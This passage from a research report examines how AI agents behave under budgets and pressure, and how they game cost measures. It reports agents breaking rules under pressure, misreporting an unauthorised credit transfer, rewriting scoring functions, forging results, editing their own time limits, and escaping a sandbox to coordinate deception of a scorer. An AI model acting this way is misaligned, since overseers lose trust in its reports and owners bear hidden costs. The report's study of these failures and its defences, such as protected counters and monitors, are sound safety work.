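The top three are too close to rank because the researchers trained most models only once. The larger gaps are easier to explain. The multiplier alone penalises every overspending run equally, so if all the attempts at a task go over, it can't distinguish a small overrun from a large one. Scoring any overspending run −1 generally produced the best compliance, but it rewards failing within budget more than succeeding just over it, which may have made the agents too cautious. Stopping runs at the limit kept the agents from practising beyond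 it, so they never learned the consequences of overspending.

No rule made the agents comply every time, so a developer with a strict budget still needs a hard cap in deployment.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Any Budget*, trained search agents in two phases. In the first, the agent saw a running count of its searches, and its budget shrank from five searches to one. In the second, it saw only its total budget at the start, and training concentrated on the budgets where it did worst. When the agent answered correctly, it earned a bonus for unused searches, which was smaller on questions it often got wrong.

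With five searches allowed, the trained 7-billion-parameter agent answered 43.1% of questions correctly across seven tests, compared with 22.7% for an untrained model using BATS, Liu and colleagues' budget-aware system. Most of that gap probably comes from learning to search at all, since the best agent trained without varying budgets scored 40.3%. Training with varying budgets seems to have added about three percentage points.

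Sun and colleagues also tested whether the bonus led agents to give up too soon. On one test of about 12,600 questions, removing the bonus lowered accuracy from 37.5% to 34.8% and raised the average number of searches from about 1.1 to 1.5. The agent trained with the bonus got 417 questions right that the agent trained without it got wrong, and got 77 wrong that the other got right. In 41 of those 77, it had stopped with searches left.

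### Whether a model needs this training

Some models can respond to a budget without special training. Liu and colleagues' tracker improved Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores with no further training, and GPT-6 Astra can keep to a requested working time. The models in this section that hardly responded to a display had 9 billion parameters or fewer.

But large commercial models may already have had such training. Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 to use its token count, and Lamb and colleagues report that the developers of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, two recent Chinese models, used penalties for cost or overspending. If a finished model responds well to a countdown, it might not have done so without that training. A developer using a small open model will therefore probably need to train it, while one using a large commercial model can try the display first.

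Training also affects whether the agent needs the display afterwards. Sun and colleagues' agent did no better with a running count than with the total alone. When they kept the count throughout training and then removed it, accuracy fell, especially with small budgets. A developer should therefore finish training with the same display the agent will have when deployed.

None of these experiments reports unwanted changes separately. AppWorld's tests fail a run that makes changes the task didn't call for, but Lamb and colleagues give only the overall success rate, so their results don't show whether training made such changes more or less common. One habit the agents learned could cause unwanted changes. When the researchers limited turns, the trained agents made more app calls in each turn, as the prompt had advised. They made about 1.9 calls per turn with a budget of 10 turns and about 1.5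 with a budget of 32, while the agents trained on success alone made about one. This saves turns, but the agent can't read one result before the next call runs, which is the same risk as with the combined find-and-delete tool described earlier.

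## Whether scarcity leads agents to break rules

An agent that runs short of calls, time or money can stop and report what it has done, or it can take a risk or break a rule to finish. In several recent tests, agents often broke rules under pressure, mostly when they couldn't reach their goal any other way. But those tests combined shortages with urgent messages, rising targets or broken tools, so they don't show how agents would respond to a count of remaining calls alone.

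### Gambling with the last call

Suppose an agent needs three more points to complete a task. On each call, it can either earn one point for certain or take a 10% chance of earning three points and otherwise get nothing. The certain option earns more on average, 1 point compared with 0.3. But with one call left, the agent can complete the task only by gambling, so it should gamble if completion is all that counts.

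| Calls left | Chance of completing with certain points | Chance of completing by gambling every time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 27% |
| 2 | 0% | 19% |
| 1 | 0% | 10% |

The agent takes the safe option with three calls left and gambles with two, although its goal hasn't changed. If the agent's owner could use a partial result, the gamble gets her 0.7 points less on average. If fewer than three points are useless to her, she should want the gamble too, unless losing it does damage. For example, a mailbox agent on its last call might delete a folder without reading it, which would do damage if the folder held anything important.

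The developer can change this choice by giving credit for partial results. In this example, the agent should take the guaranteed point if one point is worth more than a tenth of a completed task.

### When the agent doesn't pay for its losses

Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, show that an agent can also have a reason to gamble when it has no target to reach. In their model, each reward or loss changes the agent's budget, and the run ends when the budget reaches zero. An agent with a budget of $b$ that gets an outcome worth $R$ therefore experiences

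$$\max(-b, R).$$

With a budget of 10, it can't lose more than 10, even if its action costs someone else 100.

Their example is an assistant whose budget is the user's satisfaction. The user leaves if it reaches zero. With a budget of 10 and one answer left to give, the assistant has these options:

| Answer | Possible outcomes | Average for the user | Average for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 always | 1 | 1 |
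| Moderate answer | +10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | +10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is best for the user, but the agent does better with the very detailed one because it doesn't bear most of the possible loss. A larger penalty wouldn't help, since the agent loses 10 whether the outcome is worth −100 or −1,000. The developer would have to raise the reward for a safe alternative to rule out the worst outcome, in this case by making a request for more detail worth more than 9.

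The model predicts that an agent with a small budget will be too cautious when many rounds remain, because running out early would mean losing a lot of future reward. When few rounds remain, it predicts that the agent will gamble.

The model fits tool-using agents only loosely. In the model, success refills the budget, but a web agent that finds the right page doesn't usually get more calls. The model also assumes that the agent knows the odds and calculates perfectly. And it concerns risky choices, which may or may not break a rule.

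Jarne Ornia and colleagues also ran a small test on five language models. Each started with \$1 and chose between a silver coin, which always paid \$1, and a gold coin, which won or lost \$10 with equal probability. The game stopped if the money ran out. Over three rounds, a player who doesn't have to pay debts ends with an average of \$6.88 after starting with gold and \$6.50 after starting with silver. A player who had to pay them would prefer silver, because three silver flips gain \$3, while a gold flip followed by silver gains only \$1 on average.

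The three reasoning models, which included OpenAI's o3, chose gold when the game had three rounds and silver when it had ten. Two models without extended reasoning chose silver in both cases, and so did the reasoning models when told to answer quickly. The researchers present this as an illustration, not a statistical result. The prompt told the models to maximise expected returns without saying who would pay a debt, so they may have treated the game as a puzzle, and their choices may not show how they would treat an owner's money.

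### Rules that block the goal

Jiang and Tang (2026) tested rule-breaking directly in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*. They use "agentic pressure" to mean the conflict that develops when an agent runs out of permitted ways to reach its goal. This pressure can come from a shortage of time or money, tools that keep failing, or a user who stresses how much is at stake.

They adapted three existing sets of agent tasks and added a medical scenario. In each, they put a strict rule in conflict with the user's goal. For example, an agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by 9 a.m. without flying. Some tasks had no solution that followed the rules, so the right response was to refuse and explain why.

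They measured rule adherence as the average share of applicable rules that the agent followed at each step:

| Model | Rule adherence, low to high pressure | Goal success, low to high pressure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.711 to 0.545 | 0.609 to 0.690 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.692 to 0.468 | 0.663 to 0.585 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.431 to 0.397 | 0.481 to 0.500 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.458 to 0.328 | 0.122 to 0.116 |
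| Qwen3-8B | 0.426 to 0.322 | 0.131 to 0.092 |

Every model followed fewer rules under high pressure. GPT-4o also succeeded more often, which Jiang and Tang interpret as a sign that it sacrificed safety to reach its goals. This may be right, but their measure of success counts both goals reached by breaking rules and justified refusals of impossible tasks, so either could explain the increase. Gemini succeeded less often even though it also broke more rules.

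They also argue that better reasoning makes the problem worse, because stronger models wrote more elaborate justifications for breaking rules. The adherence figures offer little support for this, since GPT-4o lost 23% of its original adherence under pressure and the much smaller Qwen3-8B lost 24%.

In the Tokyo example, the agent searched for trains, found that the fastest would arrive five hours late, and decided to book a flight as an exception because the trip was urgent. When the researchers removed the urgent wording but kept the conflict, the agent refused. The urgency therefore seems to have mattered here, though one example can't show how often it does.

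These results probably don't predict how often current agents break rules in ordinary work. The models are old (GPT-4o dates from 2024), and the researchers designed the tasks so that following the rules got in the way of success. The researchers suggest that real stakes would make agents behave even worse than the written urgency in their tests did. That is possible, but most real tasks can be finished within the rules, which should make violations less common.

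### Keeping pressure cues from the planner

Jiang and Tang also tried separating the part of the agent that plans from the part that runs the tools. The planner didn't see the urgent messages or deal directly with failing tools. Under high pressure, this changed rule adherence as follows:

| Model | Drop in adherence, ordinary agent | Drop with the separate planner |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.224 | 0.125 |
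| GPT-4o | 0.166 | 0.146 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.130 | 0.047 |

Using a separate planner nearly halved Gemini's drop in rule adherence under pressure but made little difference to GPT-4o's. Qwen's drop also shrank, but partly because the separate planner followed fewer rules even under low pressure. Under high pressure, Qwen's adherence rose only from 0.328 to 0.354. Other remedies did no better for GPT-4o, whose adherence fell by 0.172 when the prompt repeated the rules prominently and by 0.180 when the agent had to criticise its own plan first.

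Hiding pressure from the planner can also hide facts it needs. A planner that isn't given the deadline can't choose a faster route to meet it, and one that isn't told a tool has failed may keep including that tool in the plan. A developer could instead tell the planner how much time and how many calls remain, but leave out pleas and warnings. Jiang and Tang didn't test this version.

In a later paper, Jiang, Luo and Tang (2026), in *Agentic Pressure*, describe pressure as a ratio that the user's urgency multiplies:

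$$\text{pressure} \propto \frac{\text{work still required}}{\text{resources left}} \times \text{urgency}.$$

If an agent needs 12 more steps but has only 6 left, the ratio of steps needed to steps left is 2. The paper predicts that the agent will break a rule once the pressure to succeed outweighs the penalty for breaking it. It also argues that pressure must grow without limit as resources run out, even if nothing goes wrong. This doesn't follow, because the remaining work shrinks too. An agent that goes from needing ten steps with ten left to needing one with one left has a ratio of 1 throughout.

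Jiang and colleagues describe the equations as conceptual. They report the same experimental figures as the earlier paper, so the results aren't independent evidence for the theory.

### Raising the pressure in steps

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested how 12 models responded to steadily increasing pressure. Its 979 scenarios covered four high-risk areas, including cybersecurity. Each offered a permitted tool and a forbidden one, either of which would achieve the goal. The prompt named the forbidden tool and explained the harm it would do. All the tools were simulated.

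The permitted tool always returned an error, and the agent was told that the fault lay with the service and not with its request. Only the forbidden tool could complete the task. If the agent didn't use it, the harness sent up to 12 messages that applied more and more pressure, often from more senior people. The researchers tested six kinds of pressure separately:

- time, with deadlines that shrank from more than six months to less than an hour
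- financial losses
- shortages of computing resources, ending with a single tool call left
- threats to the agent's own continued operation
- offers of more power or influence
- suggestions that nobody was checking the agent's actions

A model's score is the share of scenarios in which it used the forbidden tool at least once.

| Model | Without pressure | With pressure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% |
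| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% |
| Average of all 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% |

All six kinds of pressure raised the rate, including shortages of time and resources as well as pressures unrelated to scarcity. Models differed in which kind affected them most.

The comparison probably overstates the effect of pressure, because agents under pressure also had more chances to use the forbidden tool. Agents without pressure had one round of up to 12 turns, while the pressure messages added up to 12 more rounds. If GPT-4o had an independent 4.7% chance of using the tool in each of 13 rounds, it would do so in 47% of scenarios even if the messages had no effect, which is almost the same as its score under pressure. The same calculation gives 39% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, far below its actual 77.8%, and 25%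 for o3, well above its 10.5%.

The rounds aren't independent, so this calculation doesn't show that pressure had no effect on GPT-4o. More than 90% of its forbidden calls came immediately after a pressure message, which suggests that the messages had an effect. A control group that received 12 neutral reminders would give a better estimate of that effect.

The models understood the rule, answering "no" more than 99% of the time when the researchers asked whether they could use the forbidden tool. Giving the tool a harmless-sounding name still raised the average rate at which they used it under pressure from 46.9% to 64.2%, even though its function and the warnings stayed the same. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the rate rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. A developer who relies on effect labels should therefore make sure that a tool's name doesn't make it sound safer than its label does.

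### Targets that can't be met legally

A high target can also lead agents to break rules, even without threats or broken tools. In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, Ling, Han and Wang (2026) gave eight models economic jobs such as managing investments and setting wages. In the 258 cases where the agent had a performance goal but nobody asked it to break a rule, between 10.1% and 29.5% of its actions broke one, depending on the model.

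Some models refused a direct request to break a rule but broke it when it conflicted with their target. When a user asked an agent to exceed the limit on a risky investment, all eight models refused every time. When the agent had a target for returns but no such request, two of the models exceeded the limit in more than 90% of cases.

Ling and colleagues also ran agents for 30 periods, with a memory of earlier decisions. In one group, the target became harder every ten periods, while in the control group it stayed the same. In the wage task, the final target was 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum of 2,320. In the investment task, the later targets were too high to reach without exceeding the risk limit. These are the violation rates in the last ten periods:

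| Model | Wages | Investments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 100% |
| GLM-5 | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 45% |
| o3-mini | 46.7% | 93.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66.7% | 96.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.7% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 100% | 60% |

The control groups broke neither rule, so the harder targets must have caused the violations. Violations usually began suddenly. In the investment task, no model broke the limit in the first ten periods, but the average violation rate was 87.5% in the next ten. A developer watching for a gradual increase would have noticed them too late.

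Three models kept to the legal minimum wage throughout but broke the investment limit, so a model that follows one rule under pressure won't necessarily follow another. In a third task, which involved online prices, harder targets made no difference to seven of the eight models.

Older results from tests with performance targets vary just as widely. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports violation rates from 0% to 62.8% across 12 models, most of them at or above 25%. Some models later labelled their own actions unethical. But a performance target differs from a resource count, because an agent can have plenty of time and money left and still be unable to meet its target legally.

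### When a permitted route is available

The strongest evidence that agents can keep to rules under pressure comes from *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026), which tested ten models on seven realistic office tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one, the agent had to keep a cloud service running although its team was short of credits. It could scale down the service and ask for more credits, or take credits from another team without the required approval.

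The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. About 18 of these weren't violations, because the policy in those versions of the tasks allowed the shortcut. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none in 168 runs each, although their true rates on these tasks could be as high as about 2%.

The researchers changed one feature of the tasks at a time:

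| Change to the task | Effect on the shortcut rate |
|---|---|
| Describing success as critical | No change |
| Making the policy vague | +4.8 points |
| Permitting the shortcut | +6.2 points |
| Blocking the official procedure | +15.7 points |

Blocking the official procedure raised the rate of rule-breaking from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. Raising the stakes had no effect, which conflicts with Jiang and Tang's Tokyo example. This test used newer models and instructions with less pressure, and either difference might explain the conflict.

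The cloud-service task involved a real shortage, but agents responded to it differently. When the official route was blocked and the service was still 500 credits short, GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Some agents that took shortcuts misreported them afterwards. One said the finance department had approved an unauthorised transfer.

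Simple changes to the prompt or task can reduce rule-breaking. In a follow-up, the Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. This fell to 4 of 18 when the researchers added a reminder of the policy, when they put the limit in the prompt, and when they gave the agent an approved way to report that it was blocked. The samples are small, but the last change is especially useful because it gives an agent that is running out of calls a permitted option.

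### Scarcity in a small society of agents

Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) made scarcity permanent in *The Energy Society*. Five small models, with 4 to 9 billion parameters each, spent energy on every token they wrote and earned it by answering questions. A model that ran out of energy stopped working unless another donated some. Harder questions earned them more energy but carried a greater risk of failure.

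Halving the number of available questions from 12 to 6 per round had mixed results. In groups told to maximise their total energy, two of the smaller agents became more efficient. One had earned 0.86 units of energy for each unit it spent, and now earned 1.28. They also spent less energy deciding what to do, perhaps because they had fewer choices. The two larger models still ran out of energy in every run.

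Scarcity also did not consistently make the agents take more risks. Under scarcity, the share of attempts at hard questions fell from 38.1% to 32.8% when agents competed, but rose from 36.1% to 38.9% when they cooperated.

In a separate experiment, any agent could spend 10 units of energy to make a question worthless to the others. Only one model did this, four times in all, and only when the agents were competing. The experiment offered the usual 12 questions per round, so it doesn't show whether greater scarcity would lead to more sabotage. The rules also allowed sabotage, so the experiment tested harmful competition rather than rule-breaking. Hansen and colleagues' agents could always see their energy, so the results don't show how they would have behaved without that information.

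### Separating the count from the threat

The message "two calls left" tells an agent how much of a resource remains. "If you fail, we will replace you" adds a threat, and a broken tool or an impossible target can leave the agent with no permitted way to succeed. To test whether the count alone leads to rule-breaking, researchers would need to show it to one group of agents and hide it from another, while keeping the rules, the real limit and the ways to complete the task the same for both.

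None of these studies makes that comparison. The coin game comes closest, since its two prompts differ only in the number of rounds, but that number also changes the best strategy, and choosing either coin breaks no rule. In PropensityBench, the resource messages reported dwindling memory and tool calls, but they also urged the agent to finish, and its permitted tool kept failing. Lin and colleagues tested how well agents predict their remaining budget, which doesn't show what the agents would do to stay within it.

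In the Devin case, Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts when it seemed to be running out of context, which suggests that a count can make an agent less careful even without a threat. But nobody ran a controlled test, and taking a shortcut doesn't always mean breaking a rule.

Until someone runs the missing comparison, the safest message near the end of a budget is probably one that states how much is left and lets the agent stop, such as "Two calls left. If that isn't enough, report what remains." In the deadline negotiations, agents closed more deals with urgent wording than with a countdown, but hurrying was fairly safe there.

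## How agents game a cost measure

An agent can also stay within a budget without breaking any rule by lowering the number the harness counts while the real cost stays the same or rises. Every cost measure leaves room for this because a count records only one feature of a run. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes the problem as compression. A measure gives the same score to runs that differ in ways people care about, and training pushes the model towards whichever of those runs is easiest to produce. For example, an agent that opens five messages and archives one has the same count of six calls as an agent that deletes six folders.

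| Form of gaming | What the harness counts | What someone still pays | Trace in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer, larger calls | Calls or turns | Tokens, and changes made in bulk | Long results, or scripts that repeat an action |
| Work passed to others | The main agent's calls | Helpers' tokens or the user's time | Helpers' bills, or extra requests to the user |
| Skipped checks | Calls or seconds | Accidents and repairs | A change with no look beforehand |
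| Early claims of completion | Finished tasks | The work still to do | A report with no matching file or change |
| Interference with the clock or limit | Recorded time or calls | The actual time or calls | An edited limit, or two clocks that disagree |

Researchers have caught agents doing the last three. The first two are mostly predictions from the incentives.

### Fewer, larger calls

Suppose a mailbox agent makes ten narrow searches, each returning 2,000 tokens. The developer starts charging for calls, and the agent switches to five broad searches that return 10,000 tokens each, mostly the text of messages it doesn't need. The model reads all the earlier results again on every turn, so the ten searches make it read 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) tokens and the five make it read 10,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 5). This table uses prices of 0.1 cents per search and \$5 per million tokens read, and ignores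 the tokens the model writes:

| | Ten narrow searches | Five broad searches |
|---|---|---|
| Charge for calls | 1.0¢ | 0.5¢ |
| Tokens read | 110,000 | 150,000 |
| Charge for tokens | 55.0¢ | 75.0¢ |
| **Total** | **56.0¢** | **75.5¢** |

The number of calls halves, but the bill rises by 35%. A discount on resent text lowers both bills but makes the proportional increase larger. If resent tokens cost 2.5% of the normal price, as they do for Fable 5.1, the bill more than doubles, from about 12 cents to about 27 cents.

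Larger calls can save money. At full price, the five searches would have done so if each had returned fewer than about 7,400 tokens. Lamb and colleagues' agents packed more calls into each turn, but they weren't gaming the measure, because their prompt advised it.

A large call can hide both token use and side effects, so the harness should log how much text each call returned and how many records it changed.

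### Work passed to helpers or the user

Some harnesses let an agent start helper agents. If the budget covers only the main agent, handing over a long search counts as one call, however much the helper uses. The agent can also pass work to the user, for instance by moving 900 messages into a folder called "please review". There seems to be no well-documented case of an agent doing either to lower a cost count. Passing work to the user would be hard to spot, since she often wants the agent to ask before deleting something. The agent is shifting work to her if it asks a question it could have settled by opening the message, rather than one only she can answer.

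Agents can also learn to cheat from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 34% when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. The effect carried over to a new problem where the record held no teammates' work. There, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had earlier seen an empty record.

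These results come from evaluations in which agents cheated on tests of their work, not on cost measures. If cheating on costs spreads the same way, a developer who catches a helper agent faking its call count should remove the example from the shared record, because marking it as rejected may not be enough.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which OpenAI agents escaped their offline environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated coordinated on an unapproved bulletin board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

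### Skipped steps and false completion

As calculated earlier, even a correctly priced charge can teach an agent to skip a useful check. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models for skipped steps and other shortcuts on tasks such as processing data, searching logs and speeding up code. The agents could complete these tasks honestly. The most common kind of exploit, at 31%, was to skip a required step or forge its result.

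In one task, the agent had to prepare data, train a small model and measure its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that checked submissions and saw that the script never opened the model file. It then invented plausible accuracy figures and submitted an empty file. In its reasoning it mentioned "time constraints", although the standard instructions set no time limit. Measured by its number of calls, this run would look like a large saving. The empty file and the accuracy figures, which no command in the log produced, show that the agent skipped the work.

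Thaman also linked the steps into chains. Exploits became much more common once a chain reached a fifth step, the first whose result the agent couldn't check. Giving agents a way to test their own work might therefore help, as long as the test isn't the grader's script, which R1-Zero exploited.

### Interfering with the clock or the limit

The oldest well-known case arose while researchers were using an AI system to do research. *The AI Scientist* (Sakana AI, 2024) introduced a system that plans experiments, runs them and writes papers about the results, and reported that the system sometimes modified and launched its own execution script. *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger* quotes more details from the paper. When some experiments exceeded the time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. In another run, it saved a copy of its work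 after every training update and filled nearly a terabyte of storage.

Sakana's system may have had no indication that it wasn't allowed to change its time limit. The code and prompts that Sakana released don't forbid changing the limit, and their timing code is in the experiment file that the system had to edit. Either way, a time limit isn't a hard cap if the agent can edit it.

The best-known case in an evaluation comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how OpenAI's o3, given a programming problem, replaced the scoring function with one that always reported success. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs across one large set of tasks. But according to *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench Reward Hacking Results*, METR reported a rate of almost 100% on a task that asked models to make a training script run faster.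 Thaman also cites METR's reports of o3 gaming tasks that measured time.

Speed was the most exploited measure in Thaman's own tests too. On tasks about making code faster, o3 used an exploit 14.5% of the time, compared with 7.5% on data processing. One agent reasoned that it could improve the reported speedup by changing the number of iterations, without making the code much faster. Agents may exploit speed more because they often run the timing script themselves. A second clock, controlled by the harness and out of the agent's reach, would expose the gap between the reported and actual speedup.

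### Calls made for show

Earlier sections suggested exempting required checks from the budget, but this can lead an agent to run the checks without using the results. If the harness confirms only that the agent looked inside a folder, the agent can look, ignore what it finds and delete the folder anyway.

In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a similar habit in research agents and called it tool-call hacking. An agent makes well-formed calls and earns a high reward, but its reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools return. This arises in training when the reward covers only the format of the calls and the final answer.

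Ma and colleagues trained one agent with several sources to choose from, and it made 94.6% of its calls to web search and only 3.2% to the tool that opens pages. This isn't conclusive, because search results may sometimes have contained enough to answer the question. A second test, in which they replaced the text of a search result with the word "content", is more convincing. The agent wrote that it had found the information, then moved on. The researchers report that this happened consistently, but don't give a rate.

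Their remedy makes the agent state at each step whether the last result was helpful, and cite the passages it used. During training, a program sometimes replaces the cited passages with unrelated text and calculates the reward

$$q - q',$$

where $q$ is the probability that the model calls the original result helpful and $q'$ is the probability after the swap. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the agent earns 0.7. If it stays at 0.9, the agent earns nothing, because its verdict evidently didn't depend on the text. The new agent answered 67.2% of questions correctly on HotpotQA, compared with 61.7% for the agent that favoured web search.

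An agent could still learn to judge passages well and then answer from memory, so Ma and colleagues also reward answers that the cited passages support. A developer can use the swap as a test without retraining the agent. In the mailbox example, the developer would put a boarding pass in the promotions folder and see whether the agent that "checked" the folder still deletes it.

### Success checks that miss unwanted changes

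Developers usually pair a cost measure with an automatic check that the task succeeded, so that an agent can't save money by doing nothing. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, tested such checks by adding faults by hand to correct runs. AppWorld is the set of simulated apps that Lamb and colleagues used, and its tests are meant to fail a run that makes changes the task didn't call for. WorkArena is a set of browser tasks in office software.

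In one AppWorld task, the agent has to request money from coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. The correct run sends three requests. The tests also passed a run that sent one of them twice, because they didn't count the requests. Abrich checked 16 kinds of AppWorld task and found five in which repeating the last write added something extra. The tests missed the repeat in two of the five. In WorkArena, the check passed all 36 valid runs in which the agent filled in a field nobody had mentioned. Checking after every field caught many of these additions, but missed an extra text field or link to another record if the agent filled it in last.

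The same checks rejected 252 of 261 runs with missing or incorrect work, and the other nine were harmless because the omitted value was already the default. Abrich designed the faults after reading the checks' code, so the results show that the loopholes exist, but not how often agents fall into them. Agents did repeat payment requests on their own in 29 of 249 older AppWorld runs that created one, although all 29 runs failed.

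The loophole matters for training because three published methods calculate their rewards from these tests and train on a set of tasks that apparently includes the dinner task. An agent that sent a duplicate request would still earn the full reward. Abrich didn't train an agent, so nobody knows whether one would learn to send duplicates, but a penalty for each call might encourage it. Suppose a request times out and there is a 50% chance that it was lost. Retrying at once takes one call. Checking first whether it arrived takes one call, plus another if it was lost, or 1.5 on average. If the test passes duplicates, the agent scores higher by retrying without checking.

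The repair is simple. An added test that counted the new records rejected all six duplicates and passed every correct run.

### How much models differ

In Thaman's evaluation, the rate of exploits ranged from 0% to 13.9%, and every model's rate rose on harder versions of the tasks. These are some of the results:

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
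| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The harder tasks had tighter limits on time and memory, but they also had more data, decoys and hidden checks, so the increase can't be attributed to scarcity alone. Honest solutions typically took 23 calls, up from 12, which made shortcuts less work by comparison.

All of these models are now old. For current ones, the best comparison is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by a company that tests AI safety. It measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. The rates below come from the tracker and from Faisal's report on it:

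| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little because the margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5). The large differences are more informative, and some are between models from the same company, so a developer should test again after every upgrade. The scenarios cover cheating in general, but one is close to gaming a cost measure. An agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, which was a very good result if judged only by megabytes freed.

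Evidence from ordinary use is much weaker. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified incidents reported by users. An AI classifier labelled 87 as faked metrics, 45 as tampering with tests and 622 as destructive actions. These counts are a poor guide to how common each behaviour is, because users tend to notice a missing folder but can mistake a faked metric for success.

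### Protecting the measure

The easiest defence is to keep the count where the agent can't change it. The harness or the provider should count calls, tokens and time, and the agent shouldn't have write access to the limit or read access to the grader's files. Thaman made several changes of this kind, such as protecting the scoring code and verifying each step. The rate of exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. But a protected counter doesn't prevent large calls, unbilled helpers or duplicate payment requests, because none of these requires changing the count.

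Using several measures at once helps with some kinds of gaming. If calls fall while tokens, spending by helpers or questions to the user rise, the agent has moved the cost elsewhere. The developer should look at these figures separately, since a total can hide a rise in one of them. It also makes sense to keep a few out of both the prompt and the reward, so that the agent has no reason to target them.

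As well as penalising resource use, the harness can compare the final state of the mailbox or database with the expected one and penalise anything extra. This can catch unwanted changes that no count of resources covers. Abrich suggests this kind of check for every task, but points out that some fields, such as timestamps, change legitimately and that some tasks have several acceptable results. Someone has to list those exceptions, which is easier for a payment form than for a mailbox.

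The remaining defence is to read complete records of some runs. The UK's AI Security Institute used an AI monitor to read models' reasoning and actions in its cybersecurity tests, and treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. Asking the agent is not a substitute for reading the records. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models in those tests cheated, and that afterwards they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time.

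Sampling works poorly if cheating is rare or hard to recognise. Suppose an agent games the measure in 1% of runs. A sample of 100 records has a 63% chance of including at least one such run, but the reviewer still has to spot it. Abrich cites a test in which the best AI judge identified only 24.1% of runs with bad side effects. A reviewer with the same detection rate would have about a 21% chance of catching at least one case in the 100 records.

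*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in coding tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. A developer could do the same with a budget by leaving a dummy copy of the call counter where the agent can edit it and logging any change. This would catch only agents that tamper with the counter, but nobody would have to interpret the record to catch them.

### Telling gaming from honest economy

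In another of Thaman's tasks, the agent had to find certain identifiers in a 50-megabyte log. The honest method took about eight calls. An o3 agent noticed a folder meant for the grader, found the answers in it and copied them out in two calls. The answer was correct, and judged by calls, tokens or time, this run would be one of the best in the test.

In such cases, the agent's explanation is a poor guide to whether a shortcut is an exploit. Models with visible reasoning gave a reason for about 72% of their exploits and no explanation for the rest. The reasons often sounded like attempts to save effort. One model wrote that looking in the extra folder first would be "much more efficient" than scanning the logs. An honest agent could give the same reason for using an index that its owner had provided.

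A reader of the logs should therefore first check whether the whole cost fell, including helpers and the user's time. If only the counted part fell, the agent has gamed the measure, whatever it intended. If the whole cost fell, the reader should ask whether the owner would accept how the agent got its result. The o3 run fails this second check because the owner wanted the agent to search the log.

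Evaluators also need to carry out skipped steps afterwards on a sample of runs. If a mailbox agent left 50 folders unopened and opening them turns up nothing that would have changed its decisions, it was probably economising. What the agent knew at the time also matters. An agent that lists the senders, sees only shops and archives all 900 messages in one call has made a legitimate saving. If the log shows the same call with no listing before it, the agent skipped the check, and any good result may have been luck.

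## Testing a cost signal before relying on it

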